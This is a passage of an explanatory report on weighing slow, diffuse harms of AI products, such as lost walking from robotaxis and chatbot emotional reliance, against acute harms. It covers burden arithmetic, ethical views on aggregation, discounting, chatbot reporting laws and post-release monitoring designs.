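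ITHIM then converts walking and cycling times into energy used, takes account of the exercise people get in other ways, and divides the population into five groups from least to most active. Each level of activity has a relative risk for each of eight conditions, including diabetes, dementia, depression, stroke and two cancers. The new burden of a disease is:

new burden = old burden × (average relative risk after / average relative risk before)

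For example, if the average relative risk of diabetes rose from 0.800 to 0.804, the region would lose 0.5% more DALYs to diabetes. The old burden comes from the Global Burden of Disease study's figures for the United States in 2010, scaled to the Bay Area's population and death rates. ITHIM handles fine-particle pollution in a similar way.

ITHIM uses a different method for road injuries. It starts with the past injury rate for each pairing of victim and vehicle, such as a pedestrian and a car, and multiplies it by the square roots of the relative changes in the distance each travels. The square root reflects the finding that injuries rise less than proportionally when more people walk or cycle. If car mileage rises by 10% and walking falls by 12%, pedestrian injuries involving cars fall by about 2%, since √(1.10 × 0.88) ≈ 0.98.

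Jaller and colleagues then assumed that automation would cut crashes by 70% to 90%. They attributed 90% of crashes to human error, and the upper figure assumes the technology would prevent all of these. The lower figure allows for software failures, which they compared to a driver falling asleep or having a heart attack. Crashes with those two causes make up 9% of those due to human error. Excluding them would lower the reduction only to about 82%, so 70% seems to include an extra margin.

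| Cause | Deaths a year | DALYs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer road injuries | 270–320 avoided | 12,000–14,000 avoided |
| Less walking and cycling | 37 added | 773 added |
| Less walking and cycling, plus particle pollution | Not given here | More than 900 added |

*Health Impact Assessment of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Pourrahmani, Jaller and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the longer report, puts the harm from inactivity at 30 to 60 deaths and 700 to 900 DALYs. The upper DALY figure may include harm from pollution, since DALYs in the longer report exceed 900 only when pollution is added.

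The forecast probably understates the lost walking, because the travel model misses many short trips on foot and doesn't include taxis or cars driving around empty. The crash reduction was an optimistic guess in 2020, but it now looks reasonable for injuries, since the IIHS and Waymo figures both fall within the assumed range. Even if the loss from inactivity were five times as large, it would be about 3,900 DALYs, less than a third of the lowest estimate for injuries avoided.

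### Electric cars, shared rides and more walking

Jaller and colleagues also compared two ways of reducing the harm. In one, people replaced half of their short solo car trips, walking those under 1.5 miles and cycling those between 1.5 and 5 miles. This more than cancelled the added harm from inactivity and pollution, although road injuries rose somewhat because more people were walking and cycling.

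In the other, every driverless car was electric. This could not reduce inactivity, and in the model it increased deaths from particles, because heavier cars wear down their brakes and tyres faster. The model probably overstates the harm from electric cars, because Jaller and colleagues left out the particles that form in the air from exhaust gases, which electric cars would help to prevent.

Rojas-Rueda and colleagues expect the best results for health if driverless cars are fully electric, passengers share them, and governments set suitable rules before the cars become common. Electric motors eliminate exhaust fumes and some of the noise. Shared rides limit the growth in traffic and combine more easily with walking and public transport than private cars do.

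Getting people to share rides may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. About 25% said they would feel comfortable alone in a driverless car, but only 16% would feel comfortable sharing one with strangers. A city could make shared rides cheaper, but it should not count on the benefits before seeing whether people use them.

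### How much lost walking would cancel the lives saved

An evaluator can work out the break-even point without a travel model. Suppose that 12 people in every 100,000 die on the roads each year and that driverless cars prevent 80% of those deaths, or 9.6. Another 300 in every 100,000 die of other causes, and 168 minutes of walking a week lowers the risk of death by 11%. If the effect is proportional to the time spent walking, the lives saved and lost are equal when each person walks less by:

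9.6 × 168 / (300 × 0.11) = 49 minutes a week

The first input is about right for the United States. Rojas-Rueda and colleagues give 37,133 road deaths in 2017, or about 11.4 per 100,000 people. The 80% reduction matches the fall in injury crashes, but applying it to deaths means assuming that deaths fall as far and that driverless cars replace nearly all others. Rojas-Rueda and colleagues cite an estimate that automating 90% of American cars would save 25,000 lives a year, about two thirds of the 2017 total. If deaths fall by 70%, the break-even point is 43 minutes, and if they fall by 90%, it is 55.

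The death rate of 300 makes more difference to the result. It is roughly the rate among Americans of working age, while the rate for the whole population is about 850, because most deaths occur in old age. At a rate of 850, losing 17 minutes of walking a week would cancel the lives saved. The lower rate suits today's passengers better, because they tend to be younger. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The higher rate would apply if the cars became popular with older people, who may benefit most from them but also be harmed most by walking less.

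The World Health Organization uses this figure for walking in its calculator for the benefits of walking and cycling. It comes from studies of people who chose how much to walk, some of whom may have walked little because they were already ill. The straight line is also a simplification. If each lost minute raises the risk by the same percentage, the answer is 45 minutes instead of 49. People who get no other exercise are probably harmed more by each lost minute of walking than people who also go running.

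So far, every death has counted equally. Road deaths usually take more years of life, however. Rojas-Rueda and colleagues state that most people injured or killed on American roads are between 16 and 40, while heart disease and dementia mostly kill the old. To count YLL instead of deaths, the evaluator can adjust the first answer:

break-even in years = break-even in deaths × (years lost per road death / years lost per other death)

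The Bay Area forecast gives a rough value of 2.1 for this ratio, based on about 44 DALYs for each road death avoided and 21 for each death from inactivity. DALYs also include disability, so they are only a stand-in for YLL. If each road victim lost 45 years and each person who died from inactivity lost 15, the ratio would be 3.

| Other deaths per 100,000 | Minutes a week, counting deaths | Minutes a week, counting years (ratio 2.1) | Minutes a week, counting years (ratio 3) |
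|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 49 | 103 | 147 |
| 850 | 17 | 36 | 52 |

The higher ratio fits the bottom row better, because a higher death rate means more deaths in old age. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths therefore makes driverless cars look two or three times as favourable, even though the outcomes are the same.

In the Bay Area model, the median resident walks 57 minutes a week as part of their travel, and the forecast fall was seven minutes. To reach the example's break-even point, they would have to lose 49 minutes when counting deaths, which is nearly all of their walking, or 103 minutes when counting DALYs, which is more than they walk. Scaling up the model's own results gives similar break-even points of 51 to 61 minutes for deaths and 109 to 127 for DALYs. This agreement is partly luck, because two differences offset each other. The Bay Area has fewer road deaths per person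 than the example assumes, and ITHIM attributes fewer deaths to each lost minute of walking.

The harm also comes later than the benefit. A driverless car that avoids a fatal crash saves a life immediately, while someone who stops walking at 35 may not fall ill until 60. An evaluation of the first few years would therefore count nearly all the benefit and almost none of the harm. The example instead compares two steady states, in which people have lived with the cars for decades.

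### What robotaxi trips have replaced so far

No one has published a measurement of how many minutes of walking robotaxi passengers have given up. The nearest evidence is about how many rides people take. YipitData, a company that analyses electronic receipts, compared the first halves of 2025 and 2026 in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the Bay Area. It followed 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo in between. Their total rides with Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose by 11%, while people who never used Waymo took fewer rides than before.

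Waymo therefore seems to have added rides as well as taking them from Uber. Uber reached a similar conclusion in a document described in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo means way mo cars according to Uber docs* (2026), arguing that driverless taxis enlarged San Francisco's market and that residents also used Uber more. Uber has an interest in that conclusion because it is planning its own driverless service there. People who were about to travel more anyway may also have been more likely to try Waymo.

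The extra rides could have replaced walks, bus journeys, private car trips or evenings at home. Ordinary ride-hailing in California most often replaced public transport. Waymo's *Clean rides, clear benefits* (2024) reports that 36% of its San Francisco riders had used the service to connect to public transport, which suggests that some rides support train and bus travel. But that figure includes anyone who had done so even once, and the company did not say what those riders would have done without Waymo.

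Even on pessimistic assumptions, the loss of walking so far looks small. The people in YipitData's group had averaged 18.6 Uber trips in six months, so an 11% rise is roughly two extra rides. If each replaced a 20-minute walk, they would lose about a minute and a half of walking a week. These people were unusually heavy users of ride-hailing, and fares may fall a lot, so this estimate can't be applied to a city where most people travel by robotaxi.

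National health surveys could not detect an effect this small. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) draws on a February survey, and Batur and Pendyala put the share at 7%. Many of those people may have ridden only once, out of curiosity. If 7% of adults each walked seven minutes less a week, the national average would fall by about half a minute.

Researchers could get a better answer from passengers. A robotaxi company could ask a random sample of them at the end of a ride how they would otherwise have travelled. Passengers who agreed could share step counts from their phones for the months before and after the service reached their city. Researchers could then compare these with step counts from similar cities that don't have it yet.

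### Chatbots and physical activity

There is no good evidence that chatbots make people less active. The European Parliament briefing on AI and health gives the idea only weak support, and trials of chatbot use have mostly measured loneliness, mood and contact with other people. Chatbots could reduce activity if, for example, someone stays in and talks to one instead of walking to a friend's house. The French trial in which people ate more dinners alone hints at this, but eating alone doesn't show that they walked less.

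The break-even arithmetic works for any product, so small changes in walking would be worth looking for. If daily chatbot use displaced ten minutes of walking a week, the same assumptions would give about two extra deaths a year per 100,000 users (300 × 0.11 × 10 / 168). A trial that already asks people to give up AI for two weeks could test for this by recording their steps.

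## Reporting and weighing slow harms beside acute ones

An evaluator who has estimated both acute failures and diffuse harms still has to choose how to present them. The same figures can make a product look beneficial in one layout and unacceptable in another.

### Three report formats

An evaluator can produce a combined total by converting every effect into healthy years gained or lost and adding them up. Alternatively, the evaluator can report each effect in a separate column and leave readers to weigh them. The evaluator can also add limits to the columns, above which no benefit elsewhere can offset a particular harm.

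The table below gives an invented example of an update to a chatbot with 100 million users. It compares the effects of using the new version for a year with those of using the old one.

| | Suicides | Emotional reliance | Lost skills | Long depressions avoided | Relief from stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 2 | 20,000 | 500,000 | 40 | 10 million |
| Effect on each | 70 healthy years lost | 0.03 of a year lost (11 days) | Unaided test score 4 points lower | 6 healthy years gained | 0.0002 of a year gained (under two hours) |
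| Total in healthy years | −140 | −600 | No conversion | +240 | +2,000 |
| Range | −420 to 0 | −2,600 to 0 | 9 points lower to 1 higher | 0 to +500 | 0 to +4,000 |
| Evidence | Reviews of single cases | Weak | Moderate, from a trial | Weak | Good for mood, weak for lasting benefit |
| Reversible? | No | Often, if caught early | Partly, with practice | Some may relapse | Wears off quickly |
| Who bears the harm or gains | Users in crisis, their families | Heavy users, their friends | Students, later their clients | Severely ill users | Mostly light users |
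| Who can act | Developer, crisis services | Developer, users, families | Developer, schools, employers | Developer, doctors | Developer |

The combined total is 2,000 + 240 − 140 − 600, a gain of 1,500 healthy years. This leaves out the lost skills. If every figure were at the worst end of its range, the total would be a loss of 3,020 years. Separate columns let readers see the two deaths and the half a million students, but they do not settle whether the company should release the update.

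Limits would help the company decide, but they are hard to set. A limit of zero deaths would rule out almost any product with 100 million users. A more practical limit would cap the rate of a particular failure, such as giving advice on suicide methods, or the harm to one group. Limits can protect people from slow harms as well as acute ones. For example, a company could decide that emotional reliance among users under 18 must not rise by more than a set amount, however much adults enjoy the new version.

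### Arguments over a common unit

A common unit can reveal a burden that people have overlooked. In the sample table, emotional reliance accounts for more than four times as many lost healthy years as the suicides do, which a count of deaths and a survey of attachment would not show. This is especially useful for harms that get little research, such as the lost skills and addiction that Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for. A common unit also exposes trade-offs. A company that delays a helpful feature to prevent a rare failure is accepting one harm to avoid another, even if it never quantifies either.

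A burden account adds up losses that have happened or that a model predicts, so it is a poor measure of rare catastrophes. Suppose an AI system had a one in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. In almost every year, the account would record no deaths from this risk. The evaluator could instead enter the expected loss of ten deaths a year, but if the probability might be ten times higher or lower, the entry could be anything from one death to 100. Catastrophic risks are better reported in their own column, with results from tests of dangerous capabilities.

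Acute metrics also guide release decisions in a way that healthy years cannot. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a new model gives dangerous answers, while measuring loneliness takes months and real users. A developer can still use slow-harm figures to decide how quickly to extend a release. For example, it could give the model to 1% of users and follow them for three months before deciding about the rest.

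A single score is easy to game. The developer in the example could cut the healthy years lost to reliance from 600 to 100 by using the lowest gambling weight, 0.005, instead of 0.03. It could also define reliance more narrowly or count more kinds of relief as benefits. Companies can do the same with separate columns, but readers can at least see which column changed. Publishing the method before the results would help with any format, as would the more standardised measurement that the Stanford Center for Digital Health recommended after its workshop.

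The main problem with separate columns is that people can easily ignore those for slow harms. Two deaths will make the news before a four-point drop in test scores does, and an executive can use a wide range as an excuse to wait for better evidence. Limits make a column harder to ignore, because someone has to act when the harm exceeds the limit. Separate columns with limits therefore seem the best of the three formats. The evaluator can print the combined total underneath, with its range, to keep the trade-offs visible.

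### Whether many small benefits can outweigh a death

Most of the gain in the sample table comes from giving ten million people less than two hours of relief each. If the company relies on the combined total, that relief outweighs two deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of addition is ever legitimate.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injury will not get worse, but his pain will continue. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and no one suffers the sum of the viewers'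 complaints.

Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms across people in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He imagines a vast number of people with headaches that will stop only if an innocent person dies, and argues that enough headaches would outweigh the death. His main evidence is that most people already accept such trade-offs. A lower speed limit would save lives, but few people think it wrong to let drivers go faster for convenience. He also argues that if enough serious injuries can outweigh a death, and enough slightly milder injuries can outweigh those, then repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

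Defenders of Scanlon can reply that drivers share both the risk and the convenience of higher speed limits, whereas Jones gets nothing from the match. Scanlon accepts that a company may build a transmitter even though a worker could be hurt, as long as it takes reasonable precautions, and taking that risk is different from leaving an injured person in pain.

Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Each person has a claim to whichever option is better for them, and the claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. It is strong enough if the person who has it could permissibly put their own interest ahead of the interest of the person with that strongest opposing claim. For example, you may save your own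 legs rather than a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die in order to cure your headache. The decision-maker adds up only the claims that pass this test.

In the sample table, avoiding ten years of severe depression plausibly passes the test when compared with a death, but two hours of relief does not. The next table applies the three views to the update, then removes one benefit at a time. The sums are in healthy years and omit the extra weight Voorhoeve would give to people who are worse off.

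| View | Update as described | If it prevented no depression | If it relieved no stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything (Norcross) | Release (+1,500) | Release (+1,260) | Don't release (−500) |
| Compare the strongest single claims (Scanlon) | Don't release | Don't release | Don't release |
| Add only relevant claims (Voorhoeve) | Release (+100) | Don't release (−740) | Release (+100) |

The middle row applies Scanlon's principle strictly. The strongest claim against the update is 70 years of life and the strongest claim for it is six, so the company should not release it. Scanlon left open the possibility that numbers matter when the smaller harm is still serious.

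People who accept Norcross's view would release the update as described because it relieves stress, while those who accept Voorhoeve's would release it because 40 people would avoid a long depression. The evidence for those 40 cases is weak, so a company that wants a decision both groups could accept should study them before it spends more on measuring mood.

Voorhoeve's view also poses a problem for anyone concerned about slow harms, because the rule that stops small benefits from outweighing a death also stops mild harms from counting against a serious benefit. In the first and last columns, the 600 healthy years lost to reliance don't count, because each reliant user loses 11 days and someone on the other side gains six years. In the middle column they do count, because the only remaining benefit is the stress relief. Whether the reliance matters thus depends on an unrelated row of the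 table, which critics see as a flaw. Voorhoeve accepts that the importance of a claim can depend on the competing claims.

### Risks that people share and risks they choose

The company does not know in advance which two users will die. If everyone faced the same risk, the average user could expect to gain about eight minutes of healthy life from the update (1,500 years divided by 100 million), so accepting it might be in everyone's interest. That argument fails if some users face much more risk than others. Suppose both deaths will occur among 10,000 users who are already in crisis. Each of them can expect to lose about five days of life (2 / 10,000 × 70 years), which far outweighs two hours of relief. The company should calculate the expected effect separately for each group it can identify, and keep the old version for any group that can expect to lose.

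People also tolerate more risk when they choose it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr estimated from accident figures that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones. An evaluator should report separately the harm to people who made no choice, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi, a patient whose doctor has lost a skill, or a friend whom a chatbot user no longer calls. But the evaluator should not use Starr's figure as a multiplier, since what people accept may reflect habit or ignorance.

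People's choice to take a risk is a weaker excuse for harm from emotional reliance on chatbots than for harm from skiing. Skiers know roughly what can go wrong and can stop at the end of the day, whereas few chatbot users know how likely they are to become dependent, and dependence makes it harder to stop. Children have even less say over the product's design or its risks.

### Whether later harm should count for less

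Slow harms often arrive years after the benefit. Economists usually discount later costs and benefits:

present value = loss / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the loss. If someone stops walking at 35 because of driverless taxis and falls ill at 60, a year of illness at that age counts as about 0.48 of a year at a 3% rate and 0.69 at 1.5%. Discounting can therefore halve the counted size of a slow harm, even though the person suffers the same illness.

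Discounting can also make slow harms look larger next to acute ones. At 3%, the 70 years that a 20-year-old loses by dying shrink to about 29, because most of them lie far in the future. The loss to a user who is mildly unwell this year hardly changes. In the sample table, the loss from deaths would fall from 140 healthy years to about 58, while the loss from reliance would stay close to 600.

A year of illness is no less unpleasant because it comes later, though there are good reasons to discount money, which people can invest. The economist Frank Ramsey similarly called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). The Global Burden of Disease study discounted future health in its early editions and stopped in its 2010 edition. Evaluators should also leave future health undiscounted in their main figures. They can allow for uncertainty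 in the range, since doctors may find better treatments or the product may disappear, and show a discounted total for readers who need one.

### What companies must report by law

American laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to report acute events. California, Oregon and Washington all require operators to disclose how many times a year they referred users to crisis services, and to describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The Oregon and Washington laws take effect in January 2027. From July 2027, Californian operators must report their figures every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

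A count of referrals is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis, if detection has improved or if the service has grown. None of the three reporting rules requires operators to report how many users they have. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the Californian bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The second figure would have revealed more about the product, but lawmakers left both out of the final reporting rule.

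California added stricter rules for children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law. Starting in July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The assessment covers psychological harm only if it is severe, so it would leave out a mild loss spread over a million children. However, the law separately requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

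The law also requires independent audits, the first by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, and full reports that reach the attorney general are confidential. Researchers may therefore learn that a company has a procedure for detecting harm but not how much harm it found.

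China asks for more information about exposure. Its rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, require providers to submit a safety assessment before launch, after a major technical change, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. These figures would help an evaluator estimate exposure, but they do not show whether anyone became lonelier. The rules also exclude work assistants and educational services, where people are most likely to lose skills.

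The European Union may soon get broader assessments. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet extra duties, including assessing risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing (The Brussels Times, *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*, 2026). It is unclear how much the assessment will reveal about people who use ChatGPT for companionship, since the Commission designated it as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

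None of these rules specifically requires a company to measure lost skills. Virginia is considering a wider approach to emotional harm. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the state legislature's technology commission, suggests that companies file assessments of emotional and relational risk with the state's behavioral health department, along with yearly reports on users' complaints. The commission would check after a year whether the data were useful. The report also suggests collecting data on mental health crises from local public services, which would not depend on what companies choose to look for.

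### What to change in the product

A developer that finds a slow harm should start with the feature most likely to cause it. For emotional reliance, that could be memory, flattery, notifications or the effort it takes to leave a conversation. JCOTS suggests less flattery by default, a break reminder every two hours and an end-of-session summary of time spent. Chalkidis and Søgaard recommend that chatbots encourage users to disengage. To protect users' skills, they propose "critical AI feedback", which would exercise their memory, attention and reflection during a task.

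Nobody knows how well most of these changes work. JCOTS found little evidence linking particular design features to emotional harm across whole populations. The trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that even a sensible change, such as making a very warm chatbot slightly cooler, could backfire. Developers should therefore give each change to a random half of users first and compare the two halves.

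### What to monitor, and when to act

After release, the company needs measurements that match the columns of its report and, for each one, a result that triggers a review. It should choose both before it sees any data, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results. The triggers below would suit the invented update.

| What to monitor | Result that triggers a review | First response |
|---|---|---|
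| Suicide or serious self-harm linked to the chatbot | A single case | Outside clinicians read the conversations, and the developer fixes any failure |
| Emotional reliance, new version against old | A statistically significant rise two weeks running | Pause the release and test memory and warmth separately |
| Emotional reliance among users under 18 | A rise of more than 0.05 percentage points, whatever the benefits | Return this group to the old version |
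| Students' scores without AI | A fall of 3 points or more after three months | Give hints instead of answers by default |

Death rates could not serve as the reporting trigger for suicides. At the American rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 14,000 of the 100 million users would die by suicide each year anyway, and chance alone could move that number by more than 200. Two extra deaths would not be detectable in the total, so someone has to examine individual cases.

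Emotional reliance is easier to monitor statistically, but this requires a large sample. The 20,000 extra cases would raise the share of reliant users from, say, 0.15% to 0.17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would need about 630,000 users on each version, even with a classifier that made no mistakes. That is feasible for a company with 100 million users.

Frequent checks create false alarms. If a weekly test has a one in 40 chance of wrongly showing a rise, and each result is independent, it will give at least one false alarm in 73% of years. Requiring the test to show a rise two weeks in a row cuts this to about 3%. Missing data should also trigger a review, since otherwise a company could avoid bad news by running a poor survey.

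### Updates as natural experiments

Frequent updates make chatbots difficult to study. *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that safety findings quickly become outdated as the models change. Parikh and colleagues note that an update can change what a person is exposed to between two measurements. A year-long study may therefore average the effects of several versions, so researchers should record which versions each participant used.

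But updates also create opportunities. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating changes in a platform's safety filters, or in the law, as natural experiments, in which an outside event changes some people's exposure and not others'. Researchers can then compare the two groups:

effect = change in the group that got the update − change in the group that did not

Suppose the share of lonely users rises from 20% to 23% in countries that receive an update, and from 20% to 22% in countries still waiting for it. The update's estimated effect is one percentage point, because the share also rose by two points in the countries without it. This assumes that loneliness would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, which researchers can check by seeing whether it changed equally in earlier months. They also have to measure loneliness the same way throughout. If everyone gets the update on the same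 day, there is no comparison group, so companies should release updates in stages and choose at random who gets them first.

Adam's Law could provide another natural experiment. From July 2027, companion chatbots in California must by default limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day, switch off notifications and stop carrying memories between conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers. Only parents can change these settings. Researchers could compare the loneliness, sleep and school results of 17-year-olds with those of 18-year-olds, before and after the law takes effect. Many people leave school or home at about 18, so researchers should also measure how the gap between the two ages changes in states without similar rules.

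Such a study would estimate the effect of all the new settings together, not of the time limit alone. It could also underestimate that effect if teenagers lied about their age or if 18-year-olds spent less time with chatbots because their younger friends did. If companies applied the Californian settings nationwide, more children would get the protection, but researchers would lose the comparison between states.
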